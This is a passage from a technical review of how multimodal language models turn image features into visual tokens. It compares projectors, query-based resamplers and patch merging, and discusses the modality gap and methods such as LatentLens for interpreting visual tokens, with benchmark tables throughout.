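| Grouping, θ = 0.5 | 35.7 on average | 65.0 | 77.0 | 60.6 | 1,458.2 | 57.1 |
| Grouping, θ = 0.3 | 13.5 on average | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 1,462.8 | 55.4 |

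With less than a quarter of the tokens, the model did about as well as LLaVA-1.5 overall. It scored higher on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, and lower on MME. With 13.5 tokens, it lost about three points each on VQA-v2, GQA and TextVQA. LLaVA's 576 tokens are therefore highly redundant for these benchmarks, and the main benefit of grouping is that it greatly reduces computation.

The tokens resemble words only in how they divide the image. Lee and colleagues train the adapter with the usual loss on text, which doesn't require a token for a dog to resemble the embedding of "dog". The groups also don't have to match objects. Some of CLIP's patch vectors describe the whole image and are similar to each other regardless of position, so grouping by similarity could combine them into one token that doesn't correspond to any one object.

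Lee and colleagues support their design by reporting that visual tokens from an MLP projector had an average cosine similarity of 0.38 to each other, compared with 0.04 for text tokens. They take this as a sign of redundancy, but similarity would also rise if the projector added the same vector to every visual token, even if the tokens' contents had nothing in common. For vectors of length 1, an average similarity of 0.38 corresponds to a mean vector of length 0.62. The measurement may therefore partly reflect a modality gap inside the language model. The benchmark scores with few tokens are better evidence of redundancy.

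### When the language model trains too

In most of these models, the language model changes along with the projector, so the data determine their combined effect but not how much each contributes. In a toy model with one number for each part, the output is $y = w\,p\,v$, where v is the input, p is the projector and w is the language model. If the right output is 6v and w is frozen at 2, then p has to be 3. If both can change, p = 1 with w = 6 works equally well, as does any other pair whose product is 6.

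Real language models are less free than this because they must still process text correctly with the same weights, but they have enough capacity to treat visual tokens separately. If a visual token is far from all word embeddings after LLaVA's instruction stage, the projector may never have learned to match them, or the language model may have adapted to the projector's output and made matching unnecessary. Fine-tuning also changes the features inside the language model, so researchers' labels for the original text model's features may no longer apply.

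In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) trained only a linear projector, keeping the CLIP encoder and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 language model frozen in both training stages. Existing sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 therefore still fitted the language model exactly, and any adaptation to images had to take place in the projector's single matrix. Venhoff et al. found that visual tokens matched the model's text features best from around layer 18 of 26.

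The frozen model worked, but less well than LLaVA-1.5. It scored 39.6 on GQA, compared with 62.0 for LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, it got 73% of questions right, compared with 87%. Its language model is also less than a third the size of LLaVA-1.5's, so freezing accounts for only some of the difference. Verma and colleagues used the same language model throughout their experiments, and training it along with the projector raised the score on leaf diseases from 0.22 to 0.60.

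Freezing the language model makes the projector's contribution clear, but few developers would deploy such a model. A projector may learn a different solution when the language model is trained with it, so results from frozen models may not hold for LLaVA-1.5. One way to connect the two cases would be to save LLaVA's projector after the caption stage, when the language model is still unchanged, and compare its visual tokens with those produced after the instruction stage. Any difference in the tokens would come from the projector. Pairing the saved projector with the fine-tuned language model would show how far the projector and language model had adapted to each other during the instruction stage.

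## Query-based resamplers

Most projectors produce one visual token per patch, so a larger image or a video makes the language model's input longer. A resampler uses a fixed set of queries, so the language model might receive only 32 or 64 visual tokens, whatever the size of the image. Shorter inputs save a lot of computation. *MS-Resampler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that cutting LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens from 576 to 144 reduces total computation from 3.82 to 0.94 trillion operations.

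### How a query reads an image

A query is a vector that the model learns during training and then reuses for every image. It reads the image through cross-attention, a form of attention in which the queries come from one set of vectors and the information from another. With patch vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and queries $q_1, \dots, q_M$, the basic version has four steps:

1. Two learned matrices turn each patch vector into a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The key determines how much attention the patch gets, and the value is the information it passes on.
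2. Query i gives every patch a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{c}$, where c is the number of coordinates in a key.
3. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, $a_{ij} = \exp(s_{ij}) / \sum_l \exp(s_{il})$.
4. The output is the weighted sum of the values, $y_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.

Each query produces one output, so M queries give M visual tokens regardless of the number of patches. Actual resamplers run several sets of these weights in parallel, called heads, and usually stack several layers.

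Because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, shuffling the patch vectors would leave every output unchanged. An output can therefore include a patch's position only if the patch vector contains it. The order of the outputs doesn't indicate position either, because it is the fixed order of the queries. In LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, the 30th visual token always comes from the sixth patch in the second row.

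### Flamingo and BLIP-2

Two models established this kind of adapter. The first was DeepMind's *Flamingo* (2022), whose Perceiver Resampler turns any number of image or video features into 64 vectors. *Adding Multimodal Capabilities to a Text-only Translation Model* (2024) writes one of its layers as

$$\lambda' = \lambda + \mathrm{Attention}\big(Q = \lambda,\; K = V = [w, \lambda]\big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda' + \mathrm{FF}(\lambda')$$

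Here w stands for the patch vectors, λ for the current state of the queries and FF for a small MLP. The keys and values include the queries as well as the patches, so each query can attend to the other queries and to the image. After the first layer the queries contain information about the image, so what they attend to in later layers depends on what they have already extracted.

Flamingo's frozen language model attends to the 64 visual vectors through extra cross-attention layers placed between its own layers, rather than receiving them in the text sequence. In a 3-billion-parameter version, the Perceiver Resampler gave an overall score of 70.7, compared with 66.7 for an ordinary transformer and 66.6 for an MLP with a similar parameter budget. This result may not carry over to models like LLaVA, which put the visual tokens in the input sequence and also train the language model.

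*BLIP-2* (Li et al., 2023) introduced the second design, the Q-Former, a small transformer initialized with weights from BERT, a text encoder. Its 32 queries, each a vector of 768 numbers, attend to one another in every block and to the image features in every other block. The Q-Former has 188 million parameters, about nine times as many as LLaVA-1.5's projector. CLIP's encoder produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers for a 224-pixel image, and the Q-Former reduces these to about an eleventh as many numbers.

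Training has two stages. The first trains the Q-Former on images and captions, without the large language model, using three losses at once. The losses differ in how the queries and caption tokens can attend to each other.

- The contrastive loss works like CLIP's. The queries and the caption can't see each other, and the similarity of an image to a caption is that of the caption's vector to the closest of the 32 query outputs.
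- The generation loss trains the Q-Former to write the caption. The caption's tokens can see the queries but not the image, so everything they use from the image has to pass through the queries.
- The matching loss trains a classifier to judge whether an image and a caption belong together. Here the queries and the caption see each other fully, and many of the wrong captions are deliberately similar to the right one.

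In the second stage, a linear map projects the Q-Former's 32 output vectors to the dimension of the language model's embeddings, and the Q-Former trains on the usual language-modeling loss while the language model stays frozen. Training used 129 million images, with 250,000 steps in the first stage and 80,000 in the second.

Without the first pre-training stage, BLIP-2 answered questions about images much less accurately. With OPT, one of its two types of language model, accuracy fell as training went on. The BLIP-2 paper calls this catastrophic forgetting, but the language model's weights were frozen, so the deterioration must have been in the adapter.

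BLIP-2 describes its first training stage as helping to bridge the modality gap, but measures this by accuracy rather than by the distance between vectors. The contrastive loss compares the queries with text vectors from the Q-Former's own text half, which the language model never uses. Neither stage has a loss that pulls the visual tokens towards the language model's word embeddings, so these tokens can lie as far from those embeddings as a projector's tokens can.

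### What the queries attend to

There is only weak evidence that each query specialises in one kind of content, such as animals or backgrounds. Such specialisation would let researchers label the queries once and reuse the labels for every image. *Slot-VLM* (2024) maps the attention of BLIP-2's 32 queries on two images. A single query attended to different regions in different heads, and within a head, a few queries usually captured most of the information. The maps gave no clear sign that different queries had learned different meanings.

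*DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines a Q-Former with 64 queries, using maps that combine attention weights with gradients. In a picture of zebras, some queries responded to whole animals and others to body parts, stripes or the distant background. But many queries duplicated each other. In a picture of several remote controls, two queries picked out nearly the same corner of one remote, while none clearly preserved the purple and red buttons mentioned in the caption. The language model then attended to the wrong part of the picture. These individual examples illustrate how a Q-Former can lose detail, but they don't establish how often it does.

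Queries can specialise by position under other conditions. *Dynamic Query Selection for Fast Visual Perceiver* (2022) examines a resampler-like network for images alone. Each query learned to attend to a particular position when there were 64, making the network behave much like an ordinary vision encoder, but covered a region when there were only 16. Specialisation therefore seems to depend on the number of queries and the training task.

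Queries trained on captions tend to favour what captions mention. *Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) shows a resampler that attended mostly to a man in the foreground and little to the meals, cups and people around him. *Lost in Space* (Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar preference in a test of whether a linear classifier could read object locations from BLIP-2's query outputs. The classifier did better on categories of large objects and worse on objects far from the centre of the image.

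They ran the test twice, first with the Q-Former frozen and then with it trained along with the classifier. Guessing would score 50 on the second and third tasks.

| Task | Q-Former frozen | Q-Former trained too |
|---|---|---|
| Give the coordinates of a described object | 30.3 | 71.7 |
| Judge a statement about how two objects are placed | 65.0 | 80.5 |
| Judge which ninth of the image an object is in | 69.5 | 81.4 |

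Little location information was thus easy to read from the frozen Q-Former's output, and a four-layer classifier raised the first score only to 34.5. Pantazopoulos and colleagues blame the training objectives and conclude that the architecture can preserve location. Their evidence about the architecture is limited, however, because the Q-Former in these tests also received the description, so after training it could pick out the one object described. Keeping the positions of everything in the picture without knowing which object will matter is harder, and BLIP-2's queries have to do this when they receive only the image.

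InstructBLIP, a later model whose Q-Former was trained further on instructions, did worse on all three tasks when frozen, scoring 19.9 on the first. Pantazopoulos and colleagues suggest that its language model could answer many training questions well without much visual detail, so training did little to make the Q-Former keep providing it.

### Pooling and merging neighbouring patches

A model can also shorten the sequence without queries by combining adjacent patches. Gemma 3's encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors in a 64 by 64 grid. The adapter average-pools each 4 by 4 block, weighting all 16 patches equally regardless of the image's content, and then applies a linear map. This produces 256 visual tokens in a 16 by 16 grid, each corresponding to a known square of the image 56 pixels wide.

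Averaging loses the differences between the patches in a block. Pixel-unshuffle avoids this by joining the patch vectors end to end. For a 2-by-2 block of patches with 1,024 numbers each, this gives a vector of 4,096 numbers, which an MLP turns into one visual token. The MLP can still discard information, but it can learn what to keep. Cha and colleagues' C-Abstractor instead uses convolutions, small learned filters that combine neighbouring vectors, before and after average pooling.

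Several leading open models now merge neighbouring patches. Alibaba's Qwen-VL used a resampler in 2023, but its successor Qwen2.5-VL merges patches with an MLP, as Li and colleagues note in *Lost in Embeddings*. The open InternVL models use pixel-unshuffle and an MLP, according to *SAVERA* (2026).

Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLaVA-UHD v4*, also chose pixel-unshuffle over a resampler, because it preserves the coarse layout of the image, whereas a resampler has to learn spatial relations from data, and because it scored higher in their tests. For their final model, they moved part of the merging into the vision encoder, after its sixth layer. This reduced the encoder's computation by 56% while keeping average accuracy within 0.8 points of the version that merges only after the encoder.

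### Comparisons at equal token counts

The experiments below give both adapters the same number of tokens, because comparing a 32-query resampler with a 576-token projector would mix the effect of the design with that of the token count. Within each experiment, the encoder, language model and training data are also the same. The MS-Resampler scores are percentages of LLaVA-1.5's performance with all 576 tokens, averaged over ten benchmarks. The query-based model in that comparison is MQT-LLaVA, an earlier variant of LLaVA.

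| Experiment | Tokens | Query-based | Grid-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues, six spatial tasks | 144 | 43.9 | 53.5 (C-Abstractor) |
| Same tasks | 256 | 45.6 | 52.6 (linear), 56.3 (C-Abstractor) |
| Yao and colleagues, six spatial tasks | 144 | 40.9 | 56.0 (average pooling) |
| Same models, GQA | 144 | 48.6 | 54.1 (average pooling) |
| Same models, locating objects (RefCOCO) | 144 | 15.1 | 43.4 (average pooling) |
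| Li and colleagues, *MS-Resampler* | 144 | 97.1% | 96.9% (pixel-unshuffle) |
| Same benchmarks | 36 | 94.7% | 91.6% (pixel-unshuffle) |
| Fang and colleagues, 8 million training examples | 1/4 of patches | 64.8 | 71.7 (pixel-unshuffle) |
| Same benchmarks, 8 million examples | 1/16 of patches | 67.7 | 68.8 (pixel-unshuffle) |
| Same benchmarks, 16 million examples | 1/16 of patches | 70.4 | 70.8 (pixel-unshuffle) |

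Grid-based adapters usually outperform resamplers, but this cannot be mainly because resamplers output fewer tokens than the image has patches. In Cha and colleagues' experiment with 256 tokens, the image also had 256 patches, yet the resampler scored seven points below the linear projector. With 8 million examples, Fang and colleagues' resampler scored 64.8 when it kept a quarter of the tokens and 67.7 when it kept a sixteenth. If too few tokens were the main problem, keeping more should have raised the score.

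A more likely explanation is that query-based resamplers are harder to train. A grid-based adapter has the image's layout built in, while the queries must learn which parts of the image to attend to from a loss on text. Yao and colleagues used only about 1.2 million training examples, and they expect the choice of adapter to matter much less with plenty of data and computing power. Fang and colleagues' results partly support this. When both adapters kept a sixteenth of the tokens, the difference was 0.8 points with 4 million examples, 1.2 with 8 million and 0.4 with 16 million. The difference was smallest with the most data, but it rose before it fell, and three values are too few to establish a trend.

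The size of the difference also depends on the test. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the Q-Former did very badly at locating objects but slightly better than average pooling on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs (51.2 against 49.7). Many common benchmarks hardly test location. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that reducing LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens from 576 to one lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by at most 8.5%. A resampler can therefore score well on average while losing most spatial detail.

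Queries have an advantage over pixel-unshuffle when there are very few tokens. With 36 tokens, pixel-unshuffle has to fit 16 patches into each token, including patches of empty sky, while queries can concentrate on parts of the image with more content. Queries still aren't the best choice, because TokenPacker and LDP-v2, which also combine neighbouring patches but use more elaborate learned operations, scored 97.4% and 97.8% with 36 tokens.

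The MS-Resampler design combines the two approaches by giving each query a home position on the grid. It adds a penalty to the scores of patches outside a window around that position:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{c}} + \beta B_{ij}, \qquad B_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{patch } j \text{ inside the window} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The query can still attend to distant patches if their scores are high enough. Three sets of queries with windows of different sizes run in parallel, and a small network merges their outputs without adding tokens. This design reached 101.2% of LLaVA-1.5's performance with 144 tokens and 99.3% with 36, the best average in both comparisons. Removing the penalty lowered performance. Attention from learned queries can therefore give good results, at least when the queries start with some information about the image's layout.

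### Tracing a visual token back to the image

If a researcher finds a "dog" feature active at a visual token from a projector, they can mark the patch that the token came from. Every patch contributes to a resampler's token, so there is no single patch to mark. Marking the patches with the most attention instead can be misleading.

Suppose a query gives 0.6 of its attention to patch A and 0.4 to patch B, and their value vectors score 1 and 3 on some feature. If f is the feature's direction, the token's score is

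$$f \cdot y = \sum_j a_j\,(f \cdot v_j) = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 3 = 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8$$

Patch B supplies two thirds of the score although it gets less attention. An attention map would highlight A.

Multiplying attention by value corrects this mistake, but it still treats the weights as fixed. The weights also depend on the image, and a change to one patch changes the weights of all the others. If patch A changed so that its attention score rose by 1 while its value stayed the same, the weights would become 0.80 and 0.20, and B's contribution would fall from 1.2 to about 0.6 although nothing in B had changed. With the original weights, A contributes 0.6 to the total, but masking A would raise the total by 1.2, to 3, because B would then get all the attention.

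Average pooling avoids this complication because its weights are fixed. With two patches, A and B, each weighted 0.5, A would contribute 0.5 to the score and B 1.5, so replacing A's vector with zeros would lower the score by exactly 0.5.

In a full resampler, information also passes between queries, so a patch can affect a token through a query other than the token's own. Yao and colleagues handle such indirect routes by multiplying two relevance maps, one from the generated words to the queries and one from the queries to the patches:

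$$R_{\text{word}\to\text{patch}} = R_{\text{word}\to\text{query}} \times R_{\text{query}\to\text{patch}}$$

A patch's relevance to a word is thus a sum over all the queries. This shows where an answer may have come from, but it doesn't replace changing the patch and testing the effect.

The missing correspondence may also affect how well the language model can work out the image's layout. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to predict each visual token's grid position from its state at every layer. In LLaVA and InternVL3.5, whose tokens follow the order of the grid, the classifiers' accuracy was low when the tokens entered the language model and much higher at its peak, which came at layer 12 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and layer 7 in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. The language model can apparently rebuild the layout partly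 from the order of the tokens. An ordinary resampler's tokens don't follow the order of the grid, so any information about position has to be in their contents.

Some adapters use attention but still keep track of which patches each token comes from. In Lee and colleagues' grouping method, each token attends only to the patches in its own group, so a researcher can outline the token's region on the image, although the attention weights vary within the group. But the region only identifies which encoder outputs went into the token, and some of those may describe the whole scene, as some of CLIP's patch vectors do.

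## Where projected visual tokens lie inside the language model

Visual tokens and word embeddings enter the language model as one sequence, but they lie in different parts of its space, a separation known as the modality gap. Visual tokens are much longer vectors and point in other directions, and in some models many of them are nearly identical to one another. Even so, in most models tested, researchers can find words that describe the image for more than half of the visual tokens when they compare the tokens with suitable text vectors.

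### Length

In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues measured the lengths of the vectors at LLaVA-1.5's input for 5,000 MS-COCO images and their captions. Word embeddings had lengths of about 0.3 to 1.2, and visual tokens about 10 to 1,000. In *The Unseen Bias*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) compared four models on 1,000 benchmark examples and found a length difference in all four. The table gives average lengths.

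| Model | Encoder output | After the adapter | Word embeddings | Visual tokens relative to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.7 | 40.0 | 1.08 | 37 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484 | 56.9 | 0.86 | 66 times |
| Kimi-VL | 137.9 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 6 times |
| GLM-4.1V | 47.4 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 6 times |

The lengths of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens have a standard deviation of 45.6, more than their mean, so some tokens must be far longer than average. The adapters of the other three models contain a normalisation layer, but this isn't enough to match the lengths, probably because later layers of the adapter can stretch the vectors again.

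The encoders' outputs already have large norms, which an adapter may pass on, but the norms of visual tokens also depend on the language model. Krojer and colleagues trained adapters between the same three encoders and three language models. With Llama 3, the visual tokens with the largest norms occurred at the input, and their norms were roughly 100 times larger than any with OLMo, another open language model. These norms came from large values in all coordinates, not from a few extreme ones.

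### How layers treat a long vector

In Vicuna and most current language models, each layer works on a normalised copy of the state and adds its output to the original:

$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F\big(N(h^{(l)})\big), \qquad N(h) = \frac{\sqrt{D}\,h}{\lVert h \rVert} \odot g$$

D is the number of coordinates and g is a learned scale for each coordinate. A vector h and the vector 100h have the same normalised copy, so the layer's output is the same for both but turns the longer one less. If the output has length C and makes an angle φ with the state, the state turns by an angle θ given by

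$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\varphi}{\lVert h \rVert + C\cos\varphi}$$

At LLaVA-1.5's average lengths, a perpendicular output of length 1 turns a word embedding by 43° and a visual token by only 1.4°.

Li and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that a layer's outputs have the same length and angle for images as for text. They then measured how similar each token's states were in successive layers. Visual tokens changed more slowly than text tokens in every model, and the difference was smaller in models whose visual tokens were closer in length to text tokens.

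They also argue that slow change weakens attention, because a visual token's vector can't turn quickly enough to match that of the word attending to it. This step is less secure because it assumes that the two vectors must align inside the language model, but a visual token may already point in a useful direction when it arrives.

Qi and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which visual tokens with large norms produce very large attention scores, the model learns to scale these down, and positional information fades as a result. But Vicuna computes its attention scores from normalised states, so a token's norm can't inflate them directly. Their evidence that LLaVA-1.5 makes little use of token order doesn't depend on this explanation. Shuffling the visual tokens lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on GQA and by less than one point on each of three other benchmarks.

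Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with visual tokens scaled to the length of word embeddings. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.9% on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench and from 56.6% to 59.3% on their own questions about where coloured shapes are. It rose by 0.6 points on GQA and did not rise on POPE. Li and colleagues also report gains from adding a normalisation layer after LLaVA-1.5's projector, even on MMLU, a text-only test. Shrinking the vectors this much also shrinks the gradients that train the projector, which they had to offset.

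In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues shortened the visual tokens in a trained model by multiplying them by 0.01 before they entered the language model. The early layers then changed them about as actively as text, but the model understood images less well. Fan and colleagues infer that the projector learns to make tokens long so that they pass through the early layers unchanged. Alternatively, the language model may adapt to whatever length it receives during training. The retraining results favour this explanation, because models trained with short visual tokens did slightly better.

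### Separate cones

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, studied the directions of token vectors in a frozen Vicuna. In one setup, they trained a separate small adapter for each image, video or audio dataset, using encoders that had never been aligned with text. In the other, they trained variants of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model stayed frozen. They averaged the token vectors of each input at every layer and compared the averages by cosine similarity.

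Inputs of the same kind had similar averages, so each kind occupied a narrow cone. Images and text were much less similar to each other in the residual stream, with a similarity of about 0.1 in the first setup and 0.15 in the second. Images, video and sound also lay apart from one another.

Averaging token vectors makes the cone they occupy look narrower than it is. Suppose every visual token is the sum of a shared vector of length 0.6 and a content vector of length 0.8, and that the shared vector and all the different content vectors are perpendicular to one another. Two tokens with different content then have a cosine similarity of 0.36, but the averages of 576 such tokens from each of two images have a similarity of 0.997. Averaging can also hide matches between images and text. If words have the same structure but a perpendicular shared vector, a patch showing a dog and the word "dog"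 have a similarity of 0.64 when their content vectors are the same, while the averages of a whole image and a whole caption have a similarity close to 0. Comparing averages can therefore detect a shared offset, but not whether individual tokens match.

When Shukor and Cord instead compared only the most similar pair of tokens from each image and caption, similarity rose in the middle layers and was highest in the deep ones. Krojer, first author of LatentLens, ran many experiments on this question that he left out of the paper. In an appendix, he writes that he would not feel confident saying that different modalities occupy different narrow cones inside a language model.

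Image and text vectors were more alike inside the layers than in the residual stream. Right after the attention step, their similarity was 0.45 in the first setup and 0.58 in the second. Normalisation brings the vectors' lengths closer together before this step. Each layer adds only a little to the stream, so the original difference persists in the stream even if the added vectors are similar. The similarity after attention may not reflect shared content, because attention outputs can resemble each other when many positions attend to the same uninformative token.

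Shukor and Cord also tested whether the model uses the same weights for images and text. They scored each weight by its size and the size of its inputs, kept the highest-scoring weights for each dataset, and measured overlap as the number of weights in both selections divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of questions about images and 0.65 between images and plain captions. Some overlap is inevitable, since a large weight scores highly on any input. Even two random selections would overlap by 0.54 if each kept 70% of the weights, or by 0.33 if each kept half. Stronger evidence of shared weights is that a selection made for one modality usually worked for another with only a small loss.

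### Three ways to read a visual token

Researchers find words for a visual token by comparing its state h with a set of text vectors and listing the best matches. Researchers differ in which text vectors they use.

| Method | Text vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest word embedding | rows $e_k$ of the input embedding matrix | $\cos(h, e_k)$ |
| Logit lens | rows $u_k$ of the output matrix, which turns final states into predictions | $h \cdot u_k$ |
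| LatentLens | states r of words in phrases, at several layers | $\cos(h, r)$ |

Multiplying h by a positive number doesn't change these rankings, so length alone can't hide a token's content. A shared direction can hide it by raising or lowering each word's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the picture, as the gap direction does for captions in CLIP.

The logit lens can also mislead because the output matrix is trained to predict the next token, which may differ from the current one. For one visual token in a picture of printed words, LatentLens returned "couch", but the logit lens returned "potato", a word likely to follow it. Both vocabulary methods also return word fragments, because a word such as "belfry" is split into several tokens.

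Krojer and colleagues developed LatentLens, which compares visual tokens with words in context rather than in isolation. They ran about 3 million short image descriptions from the Visual Genome dataset through the language model and stored the token states at eight layers, keeping up to 20 examples of each token per layer. They then compared each visual token with all the stored states and listed the phrases containing the closest matches. For example, a patch of a church tower matched "clocks" in a phrase about a large tower with clocks.

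### What LatentLens found

Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. They built nine by combining OLMo, Qwen2 or Llama 3 with CLIP, SigLIP or DINOv2 and training only a three-layer MLP between the two on detailed captions. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5. At each of several layers, they took 100 patches from different images and listed the five best matches for each patch.

OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the matches using the image with the patch marked. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words named something visible in the patch, an idea related to it, or something elsewhere in the image. Averaged over all models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the nearest word embedding and 24% with the logit lens.

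On 1,020 examples, GPT-5 agreed with human annotators 84.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.68. It is defined as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, here about 0.51. This is substantial agreement, but the annotators were the authors themselves.

The criterion is generous, and the comparison somewhat favours LatentLens because its candidate words all come from descriptions of pictures, while a model's vocabulary also contains computer code, punctuation and words from many languages. Still, the candidates alone don't explain the high scores. With the same phrases and judge, 12% of the tokens from an adapter between CLIP and OLMo were interpretable after 100 training steps, and 71% were by the end of training.

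Scores also varied widely between models. Most of the nine controlled models scored between 60% and 85% at every layer. Among the existing models, Molmo-7B-D averaged 86%, LLaVA-1.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL were between 55% and 62%, and the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were between 33% and 35%. The nearest word embedding did well in a few cases, reaching 70% on the 72-billion-parameter Molmo.

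Krojer and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time for CLIP with OLMo. The last column shows how many of the five best-matching tokens stayed the same, on average.

| Change | Interpretable tokens | Matches kept, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear projector instead of an MLP | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| Captions of one sentence | 69.8% | 1.8 |
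| Language model trained too | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Model trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" | 38.1% | 0.0 |

A single matrix was therefore enough to make visual tokens interpretable. The training task mattered far more than the projector's architecture. When the task was only to classify an object as being at the top or bottom of the image, the remaining interpretable tokens matched a few general words such as "upper" and "background". The text loss does not require visual tokens to lie near words, but learning to write captions evidently gives the tokens directions related to the captions' content.

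DINOv2's tokens were as interpretable as those of CLIP and SigLIP, even though DINOv2 learned from images alone. With Llama 3, DINOv2 scored 77% for interpretability and SigLIP 62%. The encoder therefore doesn't need training on language for the projector to produce interpretable tokens. The DINOv2 models still wrote worse captions, averaging 4.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.8 for the CLIP and SigLIP models.

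### Tokens that carry almost nothing

Fan and colleagues examined how visual tokens are distributed at the input of LLaVA-1.5. They grouped tokens with a cosine similarity above 0.9 and compared the groups across 10,000 MS-COCO images. About 60% of the tokens, which they call "alive", varied with the image and lay relatively close to text. The others were almost the same in every image.

They call about 30% of the tokens dead. These tokens form one large group and receive little attention. Their nearest word embeddings are mostly punctuation and word fragments. The remaining tokens, around 10%, are sinks. Some come from CLIP, where their vectors are unusually long. Others become sinks inside the language model, where the second layer's MLP turns them towards the marker that begins every text. They then receive a lot of attention but carry little information.

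Fan and colleagues tested this by deleting tokens before they reached the language model.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Locating objects | Hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many other tokens, chosen at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

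The deletions are better evidence than the similarities between images. For CLIP's sinks, Fan and colleagues compared the average vector of each image's sinks, and averaging can hide differences between individual tokens. Deleting the sinks shows that LLaVA-1.5 doesn't need them for these benchmarks, whatever they contain. When the sinks inside the language model were deleted, the attention they had received moved to similar tokens in the prompt text.

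These proportions apply to LLaVA-1.5. Fan and colleagues looked for the same groups in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL and found none. Dead tokens seem to form in the last few layers of CLIP's encoder, so models with other encoders may not have them.

An alive token can encode several facts about its patch. Fan and colleagues made 70 images in which a single object or piece of text fitted into one patch. LLaVA-1.5 recognised only six of the 30 objects, but for five of these it also gave the right colour and number. When it got a colour wrong, it often gave the background's colour. After the researchers recoloured a digit and left the background green, the model still answered "green".

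### Why the two papers disagree about nearest words

Krojer and colleagues found that the nearest word embedding is a poor way to interpret visual tokens, while Fan and colleagues recommend it. They differ partly because Fan and colleagues compared it only with the logit lens. In early and middle layers, the nearest word embedding gave more correct object labels than the logit lens, which Krojer and colleagues also found does badly there.

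The two papers also measure different things. One of Fan and colleagues' tests checks whether an object's label appears among the five nearest words of any visual token in the image. A method can pass this test often even if individual tokens rarely retrieve the label. If an object covered 50 patches and each independently had a 2% chance of retrieving the label, at least one would retrieve it 64% of the time.

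At LLaVA-1.5's input, about 2% of the tokens on an object retrieved its exact label. This share rose to about 10% after the seventh layer. Krojer and colleagues also judged individual tokens but accepted any related word, so a patch of a dog that matched "white" or "fur" would count as interpretable. Their stricter unit and looser criterion explain why 32% can be a poor result in one paper even though 2% is compatible with a favourable view in the other.

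For LLaVA-1.5, the share of alive tokens in Fan and colleagues' paper is close to the share that LatentLens could interpret. The two sets of tokens may largely overlap, but neither paper tests this.

### Matching text from the middle layers

LatentLens can also show which layer a visual token's closest text states come from. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at the input usually matched text states from the middle layers rather than the earliest ones. For OLMo with SigLIP, most matches for input tokens came from layer 8. For Qwen2 with SigLIP, most came from layer 16, whatever layer the visual token was in. All six existing models showed a similar jump, though in Qwen2-VL it went only to layer 4.

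A text token starts as a word without context, and the early layers add information from the words before it. In the frozen models, a text token's similarity to its starting vector often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while the same measure for visual tokens often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. The vision encoder has already combined information from different patches, so its output may resemble a word in context more than a word in isolation.

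Vector length and shared offsets complicate this explanation. Long vectors change slowly whatever they contain. And if text states at layer 16 share a component that resembles visual tokens, those states will be the best matches regardless of content. Krojer and colleagues checked whether a few coordinates dominated the similarities and found no systematic sign of it, but their check would miss a component spread over many coordinates. Other methods also give a different depth. For example, Venhoff and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found layer 18 of 26.

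To test whether visual tokens need to pass through the early layers, Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 so that the tokens joined the sequence only at a later layer. The ordinary model's average score was 52.7. The average rose to 53.2 with entry at layer 4, 53.3 at layer 5 and 52.9 at layer 6, but fell to 51.9 at layer 8 and 51.3 at layer 10. The score for locating objects improved most, from 54.0 to 56.8 with entry at layer 5.

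Fan and colleagues describe this as injection into the middle layers, but the experiment shows only that visual tokens can skip about the first sixth of Vicuna 7B's 32 layers. Entering a quarter of the way through already lowers performance somewhat. Entering later also did not make the tokens more word-like. About as many retrieved their object's label when they entered at layer 10 as when they entered at the start. Flamingo is a precedent for this design, since its extra attention layers supply visual vectors at several depths.

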